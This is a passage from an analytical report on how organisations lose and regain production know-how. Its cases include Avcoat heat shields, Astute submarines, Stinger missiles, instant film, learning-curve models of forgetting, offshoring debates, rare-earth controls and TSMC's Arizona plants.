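NASA then abandoned the recovered method because it was slow. For later shields, its contractors made Avcoat in blocks, machined them to shape and stuck them to the shield. Mironova (2015) reported in *Orion's heat shield gets upgrade* that Textron and Lockheed Martin would each make some of the blocks for the next shield, and that Lockheed Martin would then do all the work itself.

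Orion's best-known heat shield problem came after this change. On the Artemis I flight around the Moon in 2022, the shield protected the capsule but lost charred material in ways engineers had not predicted, according to the Space.com article *NASA still investigating Orion heat shield issues from Artemis 1 moon mission*. R&D World reported that NASA changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere for Artemis II to stop gas pressure from building up inside the Avcoat.

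NASA still knew how to make an Apollo-style heat shield when it switched to blocks, because it had just made one for the 2014 test flight. The problem appeared after the switch, but that doesn't prove the blocks caused it, since Artemis I returned from the Moon and hit the atmosphere much faster than the 2014 flight had. Whatever the exact cause, the problem arose in a new design under new conditions. A retired Apollo technician could have taught Textron's staff to fill honeycomb cells, but had no experience of building a shield from blocks.

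### Britain's Astute submarines

Of the five cases, Astute gives the strongest evidence that an industry lost skilled people and suffered for it, although much else went wrong at the same time. John Schank and colleagues at RAND reviewed the programme for Britain's Ministry of Defence in *Learning from Experience* (2011), using earlier reports and interviews with managers and shipyard staff.

Britain never completely stopped building submarines. The shipyard at Barrow began the last of its Vanguard-class submarines in February 1993 and launched it in September 1998, then began the first Astute in January 2001. But different people design, build and test submarines, and each group had its own gap between jobs. Almost 20 years had passed since the yard designed the Vanguard class, and eight since it had last begun building a submarine. By the time Astute was ready for testing, the yard had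 not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for almost 17.

Meanwhile, employment at Barrow had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. Most of those who left were craftsmen who knew how to build submarines, but many designers and engineers went too. The yard took on an oiler and some amphibious ships to fill the time. This kept some people employed, but the ships were so much simpler than a nuclear submarine that building them preserved little of the relevant skill. The work also occupied designers whom the Astute programme needed.

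One of the clearest signs of tacit knowledge in the RAND account is that Barrow's craftsmen had traditionally worked from drawings with little detail, using their years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. The new computer system produced drawings that specified the steps, which might have helped a yard that had lost many of its experienced workers. But the remaining workers weren't used to working this way, and the new drawings caused confusion and delay until the workers adapted and the designers changed the drawings to suit them.

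Other causes had little to do with skill in the yard. The ministry had assumed Astute would reuse many parts from older submarines, but many of the suppliers had left the industry when orders stopped. The reactor needed a wider and longer hull than the starting design had, so an apparently modest upgrade became a complicated new design. Managers expected the software to save labour, but it needed extensive modification and few British designers knew how to use it.

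The ministry also changed how it bought submarines. It had previously led their design itself and kept about 50 people at the shipyard to oversee construction. To save money, it made the main contractor responsible for the design and cut its own staff at the yard to four. The contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine. It bought the Barrow yard during the competition but kept its own design team near London, at the other end of the country from the yard's experienced designers.

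The contract made things worse by tying payments to the amount of pipe and cable installed. Workers installed it before the design was ready and later had to rip some of it out. With few people at the yard and no working system for tracking progress, the ministry did not discover how serious the problems were until August 2002, when the programme was more than three years late.

In 2003 the ministry asked for help from Electric Boat, an American company that had continued to build nuclear submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers joined the work, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest over a secure data link from the United States. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard's workers a better way of fitting out sections of hull before joining them. One of them eventually became director of the Astute project at the yard. The design finally began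 to make progress after Electric Boat became involved.

This case resembles the laboratories that got a laser working only after contact with someone who had built one. It is weaker evidence, because at about the same time the ministry also renegotiated the contract, moved the design team to Barrow and sent more of its own people back to the yard. Electric Boat also supplied a hundred trained workers to a project that was short of them, which would have helped even if they had taught nobody.

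By 2009, the programme was £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over the original contract price, and the first submarine was 57 months late, according to Britain's National Audit Office. Lost skill cannot explain all of this. The original price had been far too low, partly because the contractor had cut its allowance for unexpected problems from £451 million to £133 million during negotiations. Inflation and the shipyard's overheads were also higher than expected. The navy commissioned HMS *Astute* in August 2010.

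RAND faults the ministry and the contractors for not allowing for the gap, though it does not argue that Britain should have avoided it at any price. They could have budgeted for retraining and asked the Devonport dockyard, whose staff had continued to refuel and repair submarines, to help with testing. They did not involve Devonport, even though it had some of the expertise Barrow had lost.

### Stinger missiles and instant film

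The Stinger is a small, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. When the United States began sending Stingers to Ukraine in 2022, it had ordered no new ones for its own forces for nearly two decades. The production line existed, but increasing output took longer than expected. Attempts to do so soon ran into a shortage of skilled workers and parts that nobody made any more, according to the defence website War on the Rocks.

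It is hard to say how much of the delay was due to lost skill. A factory short of skilled workers may have lost the people who knew how to build the missile, or it may just have too few trained people to build many missiles quickly, which involves no loss of knowledge. Obsolete parts are a separate problem from lost skill.

War on the Rocks also compares the Javelin anti-tank missile with the GMLRS guided rocket. Small American and foreign orders had kept the Javelin line open before 2022 but had not prepared it for a sudden increase in demand, and production stalled in a similar way. GMLRS production rose by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024. The Pentagon had bought large numbers of these rockets before the war, and the programme had stocked up on circuit chips in advance.

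Instant film is a civilian example of a restart made harder by missing supplies. Polaroid stopped making it in 2008. Almost immediately, a small company called the Impossible Project took over machinery at the last factory, in the Dutch city of Enschede, and hired some of its former workers. But the company could no longer buy many of the original chemicals and components, so it had to invent a new film for the old cameras, which even the former Polaroid workers had never made. It began selling film in 2010. The early versions were unreliable, and photographers had to shield each picture from light as it came out of the camera.

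### The five cases compared

| Process | Gap | What survived | Missing skill | Other obstacles | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium pits | From 1989 to the 2020s, with some work at Los Alamos in between | Hundreds of boxes of records and some former employees | Experience of making pits | No large factory; problems with planning and construction | Full rate expected about six years after the legal deadline |
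| Avcoat heat shield | About four decades | The Apollo design and method | Practice in filling the honeycomb | A slow process, which NASA replaced with a new one | First shield flew successfully in 2014; a later design wore unexpectedly |
| Astute submarines | Eight years between starting one submarine and the next; almost 20 since the last new design | The shipyard and about 3,000 workers | Design, construction, testing and government oversight | Vanished suppliers, new software, a larger hull and an unrealistic contract | 57 months late and £1.35 billion over the contract price |
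| Stinger missiles | Nearly two decades without new American orders | A production line | Too few skilled workers | Obsolete parts | Output rose more slowly than expected |
| Instant film | About two years | Machinery and some former staff | Probably little | Chemicals and components no longer on sale | Two years to the first film, which was unreliable |

The table is more useful for checking explanations of why restarts run into trouble than for estimating how often they fail, because most of these cases became well known through their difficulties. Skilled people were missing to some degree in at least four of the five cases, but this was never the only serious obstacle. The length of the gap doesn't predict the difficulty either. Textron made a good heat shield after four decades, while the Impossible Project struggled after two years because it could not buy the ingredients.

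New safety rules matter less in these five cases than they did for Fogbank or the Army's ammunition lines. They may matter more for pits than the public record shows, because the government can hardly copy the working practices of a plant that closed after the federal environmental agency raided it.

### What the smoother restarts had in common

Birkler and colleagues concluded that restarting an aircraft or missile line can be fairly simple if the original manufacturer is still in business and still has the critical information, such as process standards and a list of suppliers, and if the main tools still exist. The original factory isn't necessary, because manufacturers have often moved the tools elsewhere. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing equipment from the first version of the B-1, and estimated that this saved about $1 billion when production restarted.

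The five cases also suggest that keeping people on closely related work during the gap helps much more than just keeping them employed. Lockheed's staff maintained the same aircraft they later built again. Barrow's staff stayed busy too, but they learned little about submarines from working on ships.

Maintenance also helps many suppliers survive, because an aircraft still in service needs spare parts. It doesn't guarantee that every part will stay available. American forces still had Stinger missiles in 2022, but some of the parts had become obsolete. The rocket programme that did increase production had bought its chips before it needed them.

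The smoother restarts also tended to change fewer things at once. Textron used the Apollo method before anyone tried to improve on it, so its staff had a known result to aim for. On Astute, the ministry and its contractors introduced a new design, new software, a new way of building and a new division of responsibility while the yard was short of experienced people, so when something went wrong, nobody could easily tell which change had caused it.

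The C-5 is a partial exception. The restarted version had a new wing and some new cockpit electronics, yet its one-off labour was only 11 per cent of the original's. But Lockheed knew the aircraft well and had never stopped working on it. A company can probably improve a product while restarting production if it still has experienced staff, but would be wiser to make the old product first if it has lost them.

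## How fast does know-how fade when work stops?

Estimates of how much production experience organisations lose range from none to more than half every month. At the high end, Darr, Argote and Epple (1995) found that pizza franchises kept only about 47 per cent of their knowledge from the start of a month to its end. The best-known estimates come from American shipyards in the Second World War and from an airliner that Lockheed built in the 1970s. Economists call the loss organisational forgetting and measure it as a rise in the cost or time per unit. The name is slightly misleading because an organisation can lose experience when experienced workers leave, even if no individual forgets anything.

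Estimates of how fast know-how fades differ enough to matter to anyone thinking of closing a production line. If the highest are right, a factory that stops for two years has to relearn the work almost from scratch, whereas if the lowest are right, it can stop for five years and reopen with little or no loss of know-how.

### The learning curve with forgetting

The calculation starts with the learning curve, the constant percentage fall in cost with each doubling of output that RAND measured on the aircraft lines it studied. On an 80 per cent curve, the twentieth unit costs 80 per cent as much as the tenth, and the fortieth 80 per cent as much as the twentieth. T. P. Wright started the discussion of such curves in 1936, writing about aircraft. GAO's *Cumulative Average Formulation* explains that in the version linked with his name, the constant percentage applies to the average cost of all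 the units so far, not the latest one. The formula looks the same in both versions, so it is worth checking which cost a published figure refers to.

For the cost of the latest unit, the formula is:

unit cost = aK^(−b)

Here K is the number of units built, a is the cost of the first one, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. An 80 per cent curve has a b of about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8.

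On this curve, costs never go back up. A factory that built 100 aircraft in the 1970s and none since would have the same K as one that delivered its hundredth aircraft yesterday. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, dealt with this by replacing the count of units with a stock of experience that wears away:

K(t+1) = rK(t) + q(t)

The output in month t is q(t), and r is the retention rate, the share of accumulated production experience, K, that still lowers costs one month later. If r is 1, nothing fades and K is just the total number of units produced. If r is below 1, a factory working at a steady rate eventually stops improving, because each month's output only replaces the experience that fades. K then settles at q/(1 − r). With r at 0.95, that is 20 months' worth of output, however long the factory keeps running.

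When production stops, monthly output q is zero, and the stock of experience K shrinks to r^n of its old value after n months, where r is the share retained each month. Unit cost rises by a factor of r^(−bn), where b is the learning exponent. On an 80 per cent curve, each doubling of experience cuts unit cost by 20 per cent. With that curve and r at 0.95, about 29 per cent of the experience is left after two years, and the next unit costs 49 per cent more than the last one made before the stop. After five years, it costs 2.7 times as much. With r at 0.99, a five-year stop raises the cost by only 21 per cent.

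| Retention rate per month | Experience left after two years | Unit cost after two years | Experience left after five years | Unit cost after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 79% | 1.08 times | 55% | 1.21 times |
| 0.97 | 48% | 1.27 times | 16% | 1.80 times |
| 0.95 | 29% | 1.49 times | 5% | 2.69 times |
| 0.85 | 2% | 3.5 times | Under 0.01% | 23 times |

These are the costs of the first unit after the restart, and they fall with practice. If a factory with an r of 0.95 had reached its steady level, closed for five years and reopened at its old rate of output, its unit cost would start at 2.7 times the old level. It would be about 26 per cent above that level after a year and 11 per cent above it after two. In this model, a stop raises costs temporarily but never makes the work impossible.

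### The wartime shipyards

American yards built Liberty cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War. If experience fades, a yard's recent output should predict its productivity better than its older output does. Argote and colleagues tested this with data from several yards and concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly". A blog post, *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes a summary by César Hidalgo, who studies how economies accumulate know-how. He puts their estimate at a loss of 15 to 25 per cent a month, or an r of 0.75 to 0.85. At those rates, a yard that stopped work would have between 3 and 14 per cent of its experience left after a year.

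A closed line probably does not keep losing experience at that rate. With r at 0.85, unit cost after five years would be 23 times its old level, but on an 80 per cent curve the first unit costs only 4.4 times as much as the hundredth. A team reopening the line with the old drawings and tools would therefore need about five times as much labour as the original team needed for its first unit. The restarted aircraft lines that RAND studied all needed less production labour for their first aircraft than the original lines had.

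Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, built a more detailed dataset from the original records in the National Archives. It let him account for changes in what the yards were building, try other forms of the learning curve and examine the effect of staff turnover. His estimates of the rate of forgetting were far below earlier ones, and he wrote that the rates "may well be zero".

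Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says that a yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 per cent, but at 3 per cent it would take nearly two years. Both figures are hard to reconcile with a rate that may be zero, and Thompson's own statement is the better guide to what he found.

A change of product can look like forgetting. During World War II, some shipyards switched from Liberty ships to a newer design, the Victory ship. The first ships of a new design take more hours because workers have not built them before. An analyst who treats both designs as the same product will see hours per ship rise and may conclude that the yard has lost know-how.

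Thompson had already questioned how much of the yards' improvement came from learning. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997), he examined Calship, one of the largest yards, where output per worker had risen greatly. Over the same period, equipment per worker rose and quality fell, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. If much of the gain came from equipment and worse ships, the workers had learned less, and so had less to forget, than the learning curve suggests. Equipment also stays productive after its first users leave, provided someone maintains it and the next crew can operate it.

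### Lockheed's L-1011

The evidence for forgetting is stronger for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984 and lost several billion dollars. The market for airliners was volatile and McDonnell Douglas was selling a very similar aircraft, so Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each plane, which are complete for 238 of them.

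The direct labour needed for each plane followed an ordinary learning curve up to the 112th, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then began to rise, although Lockheed was still building planes, and reached a second peak with the 181st plane in March 1980.

Benkard considered several other explanations. The machinists went on strike in the last three months of 1977, but production was already low by then, and hours per plane peaked more than two years later. Lockheed might have kept idle workers on during the slump, but then hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, not when it had recovered. Changes in wages and material prices did not account for the pattern either. Adding a retention rate to the learning curve reduced the unexplained variation by roughly three-quarters.

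His estimate of r was 0.952 a month, or 0.960 after he allowed for a new version of the plane, the L-1011-500, which had a shorter fuselage and fewer doors. At 0.960, 61 per cent of a company's experience survives for a year. Only about 70 per cent of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first L-1011-500 took about 25 per cent more labour than another standard plane would have. The new version arrived while forgetting was already pushing hours up, so ignoring it would make forgetting look faster than it was. Like Thompson's correction, this one lowers the estimated rate of forgetting, but by much less, and the rate remains substantial.

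Benkard's retention rate should be used with his learning curve, because fast learning with some forgetting can look very much like slower learning with none. Once he allowed for forgetting, labour fell by about 36 per cent with each doubling of experience, which makes b about 0.63, twice the value for an 80 per cent curve. With both of his figures, a two-year stop would raise labour per plane by about 85 per cent, and a five-year stop would multiply it by 4.7. With the same retention rate and an 80 per cent curve, a five-year stop would multiply it by only 2.2. Benkard notes that when output is steady, the same data might fit a 20 per cent fall per doubling with no forgetting or a 25 per cent fall with 5 per cent forgetting. Lockheed's uneven output made it possible to tell these apart.

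The rate of production also matters. Benkard calculated that building only the standard plane, at 20 a year, would have taken an average of about 374,000 hours of labour per plane. At 40 a year, the same planes would have taken about 325,000 hours each, because less experience would have faded between one plane and the next. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that stretches out a small order to keep its line open needs more labour per unit.

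The TriStar and Liberty ship data come from factories and shipyards that stayed open, so they don't show what happens when production stops altogether. Lockheed still built four planes in its slowest year, and the shipyards were operating during a war. Estimating the cost of a five-year closure from these data means extrapolating from busy and slack periods.

### Losing people and losing practice

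The estimates probably differ partly because some workforces changed more than others. Lockheed's union contract gave workers "bumping rights", which let senior workers take the jobs of junior ones during layoffs. The junior workers could then displace others. When a job opened up, Lockheed had to fill it from within if possible, and then fill the job that person had left. One vacancy could move as many as ten people, many of whom needed retraining. Benkard's retention rate therefore describes Lockheed under that contract, and a company with a steadier workforce would presumably keep more of its experience.

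Benkard knew of only three industries with documented organisational forgetting: aircraft, ships and service franchises. In all three, much of the work is manual, individual workers seem to do most of the learning, and turnover is fairly high. He contrasted them with chemicals and semiconductors, where costs fall mainly because engineers keep adjusting the process. Those adjustments may survive staff turnover better than individual workers' skills do, if someone records them or builds them into the equipment. This is a reason not to apply the TriStar's rate of forgetting to a material such as Fogbank.

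Benkard's data could not show how much of the loss came from turnover and how much from skill decay, the decline of a person's ability through lack of practice. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, separated the two by studying ambulance companies in Mississippi. They used records of ambulance runs for injured patients from 1991 to 2005 to track individual paramedics' performance over time. Turnover caused twice as much loss as skill decay.

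Earlier studies had only company-wide figures, so they counted the experience of people who had left as if they were still at work. David and Brachet use separate retention rates for the experience of current staff (λ) and former staff (γ). If newcomers gain as much useful experience from each job as veterans do, turnover accounts for (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the total loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that from one period to the next current staff retain 98 per cent of their experience and the company retains 94 per cent of its former staff's experience. Turnover then accounts for two-thirds of the loss, the same proportion as in Mississippi.

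The two-to-one ratio may not hold outside ambulance companies. An ambulance company has to send the nearest available crew, so it can't cover for an inexperienced paramedic by giving a difficult call to somebody else, as a factory manager often could with a difficult job. Turnover is also high because the hours are irregular, the pay is low and the work is stressful. David and Brachet describe the earlier evidence on turnover, including the shipyard studies, as mixed.

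A shutdown is an extreme case of turnover, since nearly everyone leaves within a short time. How much know-how the organisation keeps depends on how much of the workers' experience it had stored in records, tools and routines, and on how many of them it can rehire. Refresher training would help returning workers who are only out of practice, but it would not recover experience that the organisation never stored.

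### How fast individuals get out of practice

Bailey (1989), in *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, measured skill decay in a laboratory. He paid 35 people to spend four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical apparatus. They returned after intervals of up to 114 days and repeated the task for about four hours, and 31 of them produced usable results. Bailey defined forgetting as how much longer their first four attempts took when they returned than the learning curve predicted for no break.

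In Bailey's experiment, how much people had learned and how long they had been away together explained 71 per cent of the variation in how much they forgot. How quickly they had learned did not matter. This helps a manager plan a restart, because both how long someone has been away and how much they had learned can be looked up. But Bailey's subjects practised for a day at most and were away for less than four months, so the results are a poor guide to how much a welder with twenty years' experience would forget after ten years in another job.

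The kind of task matters too. David and Brachet draw on a large literature about skill decay, including a 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues. For particular kinds of task, they also cite Hagman and Rose (1983), who found that skill decay was most pronounced in tasks with a fixed sequence of steps, such as following a protocol, and Bodilly and colleagues (1986), who found that people were more prone to lose speed than accuracy.

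If both findings hold for factory work, they are fairly good news for a restart. A fixed sequence is the easiest part of a job to write down, so a checklist can restore much of what fades fastest, as long as its author knew all the steps. A former worker who has lost speed but not accuracy can still make the product, though at a higher cost. Studies of organisational forgetting usually measure hours per unit, so they may record a large loss in a workforce that could still do everything it used to do. Lost speed is a bigger problem for pilots and doctors who stay in their jobs while a machine does part of the work, because they may have to take over at short notice, with no time to get their speed back.

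### Sudden losses

The restarted aircraft lines that RAND studied offer a rough check on the model. On an 80 per cent curve, the eighth aircraft takes 51 per cent as much labour as the first. RAND found that the first aircraft after a restart took 52 per cent on average. A factory that had built 100 aircraft before it closed would therefore restart as if it had built about eight, and would need to build about 92 more to regain its earlier efficiency. At the average rate of improvement RAND measured after restarts, it would need about 90. This suggests that improvement was slower because the factories had restarted partway down the old curve, where each additional aircraft adds proportionally less to what people already know, and not because the workers were poorer learners.

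The model is much worse at accounting for the length of a closure. If experience falls from 100 aircraft's worth to eight, the monthly retention rate, r, is about 0.96 for a five-year closure but 0.99 for a twenty-year one. Yet in RAND's data, longer gaps did not mean more labour per aircraft, which no single monthly rate can explain. Perhaps most of the loss happens early, as the staff disperse, while the drawings, the tools and the people who maintain the aircraft preserve the rest for much longer. In that case, a retention rate from a factory with high turnover would greatly exaggerate the harm done by a long closure.

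The same calculation could be far too optimistic for other processes. It treats know-how as a single quantity that a factory can always rebuild by producing more. That is reasonable if the workforce has only become slower, but if nobody remembers one step of a twenty-step recipe, the factory may produce nothing usable. Fogbank's bad batches were an example, because more practice at the new purification would not have put the missing impurity back.

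A record of hours per unit does not show that know-how is about to be lost, because having only one worker who knows a step adds no hours until that worker leaves. The odds that at least one worker who knows the step remains must therefore be calculated separately.

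## What happens when the work moves to another company or country?

When a company hands work to a contractor or a foreign supplier, the know-how usually survives because people still use it every day. A company that wants the work back has a working process to copy, which the Fogbank team lacked. But the people who could teach it now work for another employer, which may be a competitor unwilling to help, and their government may forbid them to teach it. Taking the work back therefore depends on the consent of that employer and government as well as on money.

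A company that wants to restart a process it gave up can get experienced teachers if a firm that still does the work agrees to help, as Britain did when Electric Boat helped with the Astute submarines. Without that agreement, the company is not much better off than if its old staff had all retired. It can buy the product and take it apart, and it can be sure that the process works, but it also has to compete with a firm that never stopped.

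### The industrial commons

In *Restoring American Competitiveness*, Gary Pisano and Willy Shih (2009) of Harvard Business School argue that outsourcing is harder to reverse than the managers who defended it had claimed, because it also damages the other companies that serve the industry. They call the skills and suppliers that an industry shares its "industrial commons", after the village land on which everyone could graze animals.

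When a large company outsources some work and saves money, competition pushes its rivals to do the same. As jobs disappear, experienced people move away or change careers, and students choose other subjects. Eventually too little work remains to support the industry's suppliers of materials and tools, so they leave too. A company that then wants to bring the work back may be able to pay for a new factory but struggle to find anyone nearby to equip or staff it. Pisano and Shih think such skills stay in one region because much technical knowledge is tacit and passes best face to face, or when people change jobs, which they mostly do locally.

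Pisano and Shih's main example is the personal computer. In the late 1980s American computer companies began paying specialists in South Korea, Taiwan and China to assemble circuit boards. This seemed safe, because the Americans owned the designs and gave the contractors detailed specifications. The contractors had thin profit margins and wanted better-paid work, so they persuaded their customers to let them assemble whole computers, then manage the supply chain, then do the detailed engineering. By 2009 the contractors designed and made almost every Windows laptop. Apple also outsourced manufacturing but kept its design skills, which Pisano and Shih attribute to its close involvement in choosing components and shaping the product.

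A country can also lose skills it would have needed for a later industry. General Motors had to have the battery for its Volt electric car made in South Korea. Demand for smaller, more powerful batteries had come mostly from consumer electronics, and when American companies left that business, battery research and manufacturing moved to Asia with it. Asian makers of chips and flat screens also had the silicon and coating skills needed for solar panels. Amazon designed its Kindle 2 reader in California, but the display came from Taiwan because making it required experience with flat screens.

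### Objections to Pisano and Shih

Pisano and Shih's account of how an industry declines is stronger than their evidence that it can't come back. They chose their examples to illustrate the argument and did not compare them with industries that had left and returned. Their list of products that the United States had "already lost" also mixes products that nobody there could make with products that manufacturers there could make, but not at a competitive price. A government willing to pay could do something about the second kind fairly quickly.

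A 2000 case study by McKendrick and colleagues argued that American hard disk drive companies stayed ahead of their mostly Japanese rivals by moving production to Asia and spending the savings on better products.

That example comes from Branstetter, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Does Offshoring Production Reduce Innovation?*, which is a more serious challenge. In 1996 Taiwan restricted its companies' investments in China, capping them at $50 million per project. When the government later relaxed the rules, electronics companies could move production of some goods, such as laptops and phones, but not others, including some related to national security. The researchers could therefore compare patents for the two groups of products, often within the same company.

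Patents related to the newly movable products fell, as Pisano and Shih would expect. But the drop was in patents on products, and patents on manufacturing processes showed no statistically significant decline. Pisano and Shih's argument implies that process patents should fall most, since process engineers depend on daily contact with a factory. The companies also patented more in the product areas that the change had not affected. Branstetter and colleagues conclude that the companies had not lost the ability to do research, but had moved it to other product areas because cheaper production had made it more profitable to compete on price.

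This is good evidence against the claim that invention must move with the factory, but it is less informative about restarts. A patent records explicit knowledge, and a company can keep filing patents after it has forgotten how to run a production line at home. The Taiwanese companies were also investing in China themselves, so they probably kept much closer contact with the work than an American laptop brand that bought from a contractor.

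Other research favours Pisano and Shih's argument. One study described in the Bangkok Post's *Factories not just for jobs creation* found that listed companies patented less in industries where imports from China had grown more. But import competition also cuts profits, and lower profits might reduce research even if nobody had lost any skills.

Pisano and Shih later qualified their advice. According to IndustryWeek, they told managers to ask how independently research and manufacturing can operate from each other and how mature the manufacturing technology is. A company can more safely hand off a mature process that its designers rarely need to see.

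### Rare-earth separation and magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. They usually occur together and are chemically so alike that separating them takes a long series of repeated steps and is often harder than mining the ore.

The United States used to mine rare earths and make magnets from them. The Mountain Pass mine in California was the world's leading source of rare earths for about two decades, until cheaper Chinese production and environmental problems at the site drove it out of the market. Magnet-making also moved abroad. General Motors helped invent the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s, but in 1995 it sold its magnet business, Magnequench, to a group that included Chinese companies. The new owners later moved production from Indiana to China. China now refines more than 90 per cent of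 the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

China has since restricted exports of the know-how as well as the metals. In December 2023 it banned the export of technology and machinery for making rare-earth magnets. Fastmarkets' *China adds technology, machinery for rare earth magnet production* describes the ban as formalizing restrictions that had existed for many years.

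In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry went further. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the new controls required licences to export design drawings, process specifications, operating parameters and simulation data. Chinese citizens and companies would also need permission to give "substantial assistance or support" to rare-earth or magnet production abroad. The controls counted teaching, joint research, hiring and consulting as forms of transfer. A rule like this would have covered much of the contact through which Collins's laser builders learned to make a working laser.

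Even a plant that had already learned the process might have needed the Chinese government's approval to export its magnets. According to CSIS's *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, this requirement would have applied to magnets that foreign companies made with Chinese processing or magnet-making technology.

China suspended the October controls for a year in November 2025, after a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension covers some processing technologies and equipment, according to Global Rift. It does not cover the licences that China has required since April 2025 for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets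 work at high temperatures. The think tank FDD (2025) says this licensing system also applies to magnets and effectively cuts off Western military manufacturers. The suspension also did not lift the 2023 ban, which was a separate measure.

A two-month pause does little to help a company building a separation plant. If the company hired a Chinese specialist in December, it might need a licence for that person by mid-January, long before the plant was running.

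Western companies have recovered part of the process anyway. MP Materials, which now owns Mountain Pass, resumed separating neodymium and praseodymium there in 2023 and began trial production of magnets in Texas in early 2025. The Australian company Lynas separated dysprosium at its Malaysian plant that May. In July 2025 the American government made a deal with MP to develop a supply chain "from mine to magnet", according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China tightens rare earths export controls ahead of US trade talks*. The government also guaranteed MP a minimum price for its neodymium and praseodymium, which suggests it saw cheap Chinese competition as at least as great an obstacle as missing know-how.

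These restarts show that companies outside China can relearn the chemistry and make magnets. They have not yet changed China's share of refining much, and a trial run is weak evidence that a plant can produce magnets reliably in large numbers. It is hard to tell from the public evidence how much of the remaining gap comes from inexperience and how much from price, permits and construction time.

### TSMC's factories in Arizona

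Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, announced in 2020 that it would build a factory in Arizona. It wanted the transfer of its know-how to succeed, so it moved people between the two countries rather than relying on manuals. From April 2021, hundreds of young American recruits trained for 12 to 18 months at its plant in Tainan, Taiwan, according to AmCham Taiwan's *TSMC Prepares American Engineers for its First U.S. Fab* (2022). Experienced staff also went to Arizona, and at one point about half of the 2,200 employees there came from Taiwan, Tom's Hardware reported.

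TSMC still had to postpone full production at the first factory from 2024 to 2025. Gordon (2023) reported in *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers* that the company's chairman blamed a shortage of skilled workers and was considering flying in people from Taiwan to help with construction. TSMC also delayed its second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

The missing skills were mostly outside chipmaking. TSMC could not find enough people to install advanced equipment, and it had trouble with safety and management on the site, according to Fortune (2024). Y-12 had similar trouble with its new Fogbank building.

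Putting experienced people next to new ones also didn't guarantee that they would work well together. Rest of World interviewed more than 20 current and former employees from both countries and reported that the company was struggling to reconcile Taiwanese and American ways of working. Some of the Taiwanese had moved their families to Arizona and found a construction site instead of a finished factory. The interviewees were anonymous and may have been unhappier than most, but their accounts suggest a harder situation than that of Collins's scientists, who had chosen to visit one another.

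TSMC had never made advanced chips in Arizona before, and its first factory there was delayed by about a year, but production has gone well. In October 2024, Fortune reported that the yield in Arizona, the share of chips that work, had passed that of comparable factories in Taiwan. This claim deserves some caution because it came from a TSMC executive and concerned early production. But by July 2026 the first factory was increasing its output and contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

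It is less clear that the Americans could run the factory by themselves. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers were nearing the end of three-year assignments in May 2026, and that TSMC might try to extend those assignments. If most of the engineers went home and the yield didn't fall, that would be much stronger evidence that the know-how had moved.

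Production in Arizona also depends on Taiwan. Most of the chips go back there for packaging, the step that joins them to other components, and TSMC does not expect to have its most advanced packaging in Arizona until 2029, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* (2026). TSMC's newest manufacturing processes start in Taiwan and reach America years later. A proposed factory in Texas would start making 2-nanometre chips in 2031, about six years after Taiwan did, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*. TSMC expects to start making the next generation about three years before the Texas factory opens its 2-nanometre production. Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced the company's foreign factories may be.

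TSMC intends to keep control. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has discussed working with Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas, but insists that TSMC would have to run any shared plant. The United States has therefore gained factories and trained workers, but not the ability to develop the next process independently. Pisano and Shih would probably still call this progress, since they argued that Toyota's and Honda's American factories strengthened the country's industrial commons regardless of who owned the factories.

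TSMC has begun talking to suppliers about equipment that uses fewer rare-earth components, because Chinese export controls could interrupt deliveries, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

### Services that governments took back

Taking work back is far more common in local government. American cities and counties pay private companies to provide many public services, and they often reverse that decision. Warner and Hefetz (2012), in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, used surveys to compare how governments provided 67 services in 2002 and 2007. Over those five years, governments took services back from contractors about as often as they newly contracted them out, up from about two-thirds as often in the mid-1990s.

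These figures show that returns were not rare, but they compare two flows, so they do not mean that half of all contracts end in a return. Some governments moved work in both directions at once. Warner and Hefetz report in *Privatization and the Market Role of Local Government* that Chautauqua County, New York, privatised some services in the early 1990s while bringing others back in house.

Governments tended to take a service back when contracting had not saved money, or when they had trouble monitoring the contractor's work or maintaining competition between suppliers. Political interests mattered too. *From pragmatic to politicized* (2021) also finds that most returns of water services in the United States were about cost and quality, not opposition to private companies in principle.

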